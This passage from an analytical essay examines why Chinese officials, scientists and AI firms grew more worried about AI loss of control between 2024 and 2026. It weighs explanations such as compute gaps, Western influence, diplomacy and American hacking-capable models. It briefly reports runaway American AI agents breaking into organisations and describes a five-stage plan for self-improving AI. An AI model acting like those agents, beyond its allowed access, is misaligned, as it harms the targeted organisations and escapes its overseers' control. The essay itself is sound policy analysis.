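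Yi Zeng, who helped grade companies for the AI Safety Index, has gone further. On 4 July, a week before the Hugging Face break-in, he said that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction has always existed, and that people must not forget their responsibility to control it (观察者网's report on the World Peace Forum in Beijing, 2026). In January the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, had published an interview with him about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. China Daily ran excerpts in English under the title *Superintelligence development* (Peng, 2026), with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry" and a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's.

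In September 2026, the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, published a piece titled *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* The scientists' record suggests that such a debate was under way years earlier. They disagreed about pausing, about whether the danger was immediate, and about whether a machine can be both intelligent and fully obedient.

Most of these statements were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, with no promotion abroad, which weakens the suspicion foreign readers sometimes have that the statements are meant for them. Logogram does think some experts may want to look like farsighted members of a global elite. Scientists in China rarely contradict settled Party policy in public, so their statements are a better guide to what they think when no policy has been settled, as was largely true of loss of control before 2026.

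### What company leaders say about self-improvement

Company leaders talk about recursive self-improvement mainly as a goal. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, regards it as a critical route to AGI. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that he also expects it to create new risks for human oversight. Z.ai said in September that it would spend about 60 per cent of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising on its next models and a "fully self-training system". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs.

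On 17 September, the day Xu spoke in Shanghai, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere published a plan for developing AI that improves itself. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes the stages. At first, an AI only carries out improvements that engineers have designed. It then starts to choose how to improve itself, and later decides what information or experience it needs and adapts while in use. At the last stage, it refines the methods for improving AI. The improvements must last beyond one task and pass to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects its own answer doesn't count.

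The researchers wanted every update to go through a verified test environment before anyone deployed it. They gave no timetable, but expected the work to be easier in software than in robotics or scientific discovery. They evidently knew the process could go wrong, but they were describing how to build it.

Other developers have similar ambitions. Alibaba publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence in 2025, according to CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025). *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) mentions a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that he was committed to building AGI.

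Developers can pursue AGI without fearing it much. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, July 2026) found that Chinese laboratories tended to define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", not as a godlike machine. They treated safety as compliance with government rules. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

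Scientists at universities and state institutes spoke up about the risks earlier and more often than the companies that train China's strongest models, which counts against the idea that capability produces concern. But companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet, so they might have some worries they don't voice. Tang's remark about oversight came in November, four months after Graylin's visit, and may be an early sign of change.

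### Chan's explanation

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in *China is scared of AI* (2026) why Chinese leaders worry less about AI as an existential threat, starting with what developers expect. Leading American companies think AI may soon improve itself too quickly for people to control, a moment often called takeoff. Chinese companies are also working on self-improvement, but they think takeoff is still a long way off because they have less compute and are progressing more slowly. Chinese policymakers seem to agree.

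A government that expects takeoff to be distant will worry about other risks first. Chan lists deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that contradict the official line on Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, emotional dependence on chatbots, and unrest that could threaten the Party. Most of China's AI rules deal with these risks.

The explanation fits Chen's essay and Graylin's observations very well. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, also treated compute as a possible long-term bottleneck in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), but he was discussing competition with the United States, not danger.

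It is less convincing about the companies' expectations. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that he thinks Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. Another reason for their calm, he suggests, is that they see themselves as fast followers and expect to reuse American solutions to alignment and security. A developer with that expectation could think takeoff was close and still not worry much. Z.ai's spending also looks odd for a company that considers self-improvement remote, although companies do make long-term bets and tell investors exciting stories.

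Zilan Qian puts more weight on what Chinese researchers think AGI will be. In an essay that Thompson quotes, she writes that they tend to expect it to develop through robots and contact with the physical world, whereas Americans imagine a sudden explosion in software. China has many factories and few advanced chips, and each country imagines the kind of AGI it is equipped to build. Compute still matters in this account, but a few more chips would not make Chinese roboticists fear a software explosion.

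Chan's explanation also accounts better for why concern was low than for why it rose. Estimates do not indicate that the American advantage in compute shrank much between 2024 and 2026, and it may have grown. If a shortage of compute were the main influence, official language should have stayed much the same. Chan attributes the change to two outside shocks, the hacking ability of Mythos and the runaway American agents. He wrote in September, two months before *Qiushi* warned about human survival, so his description of Chinese policymakers may already be a little out of date.

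### Other sources of concern

The simplest alternative explanation is that Chinese officials and scientists learned to worry from the Western debate. China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, almost a year before its own first framework. The declaration acknowledged that misuse or loss of control could cause catastrophic harm. Zhong's commentary cites Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk, and uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the planet into paper clips. American warnings now reach ordinary Chinese readers within days. On 10 September, 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) gave a long and alarmed account of an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist had published four days earlier.

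A comparison of documents from 2024 supports this explanation to some extent. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 government and company documents from the US and China, including policies, white papers and papers that accompanied new models. Researchers fluent in English and Chinese labelled the documents line by line according to the risk or form of governance discussed. Two of them then separately judged whether the countries' positions overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and settled disagreements by discussion. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on the need to tell users how a system works.

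The researchers finished in June 2024, before China's first framework and well before R1, so Chinese companies and officials were writing about many of the same risks as Americans when Chinese models were much weaker than they are now. But most of these risks were everyday ones such as bias and unreliability, and the study measured whether positions agreed, not how worried anyone was. About two-thirds of the documents were Chinese, and the American company documents came from only three developers. The researchers did not formally measure how consistently they had labelled passages. The study is a good reason to doubt that the countries had completely different concerns, but it contains little about extinction.

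Chinese leaders waited until 2026 to say more, which is easier to explain by the security threat from American models than by Western influence. Western warnings were already prominent in 2023, but Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and the break-ins became public in July. Chan adds that an American security company had used AI to build an experimental tool that could rapidly take over accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion monthly users. Such a tool could alarm officials whether or not they worry about superintelligence.

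This explains almost all of Chen's essay and probably much of version 3.0. It can't explain Xi's January remark, which came before Mythos, or the loss-of-control scenarios of 2024 and 2025. Fear of American hacking also gives Beijing a reason to want stronger Chinese models, whereas fear of losing control gives it a reason to be cautious about them.

Diplomacy is another possible motive. Xi spoke at an international conference a day after 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a new AI organisation based in Shanghai, and the *Qiushi* article appeared three days before he met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in DigiChina's forum that China can't lead on AI governance without engaging with other countries' worries.

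But diplomacy alone would not have produced many of these texts. Version 2.0 has an official English translation, but Sheehan and Singer concluded that it was mainly for Chinese regulators and developers. The regulator released it during a domestic cybersecurity week instead of waiting for the United Nations General Assembly the following week. A government that wanted only to reassure foreigners would also have little reason to start drafting technical standards at home.

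### Why the timing does not show the cause

Lu also makes the best case that growing capability explains the concern. She writes that decision-makers thought the safety of the underlying models was a distant problem when Chinese models lagged, and began to take it seriously as the models approached the frontier. The order of events fits this explanation, but it also fits the others, because their causes appeared at about the same time.

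| Official text | Chinese models by then | Other events by then |
|---|---|---|
| First framework, September 2024 | R1 still four months away | China had signed the Bletchley Declaration |
| Version 2.0, September 2025 | R1 released; Alibaba about four months behind | "AI 2027" published and widely read in China |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Kimi K3 announced the same week | Mythos announced; new Shanghai organisation founded |
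| Chen's essay and version 3.0, September 2026 | Z.ai claimed to have matched Mythos | American agents had broken into other organisations; summit with Trump approaching |
| *Qiushi* article, November 2026 | Tencent's Hy4 released | OpenAI had paused training twice; another meeting with Trump three days away |

Chinese capability and official concern both rose over these two years, but any two things that rise steadily over the same period will appear related. The number of electric cars on Chinese roads also rose, for example. The table's five rows are too few to show whether capability and concern are connected, especially since the rows were chosen because they mention loss of control. A fairer measure would be the share of all official writing on AI that discussed the danger each year. That would also include articles like Yu's and Yang's.

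Chinese models became much more capable in absolute terms, but so did American ones, and Chinese models still lagged by about seven months on Epoch AI's index. If concern depends on being close to the frontier, there was little reason for it to rise. Lu's explanation could still hold if officials believed that the gap was closing, as some rankings in the summer of 2026 suggested.

Concern may also have caused some of the growth in capability. Mythos alarmed Beijing, which then pushed Chinese companies to build something comparable.

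The best test of these explanations would be a period when Chinese capability rose more slowly while foreign incidents and Western warnings continued. That could happen in 2027 if American chip controls hold back the next Chinese models, as Moonshot's reported delay suggests they might. If Chinese officials and developers still became more worried, they would be reacting to something other than their own models.
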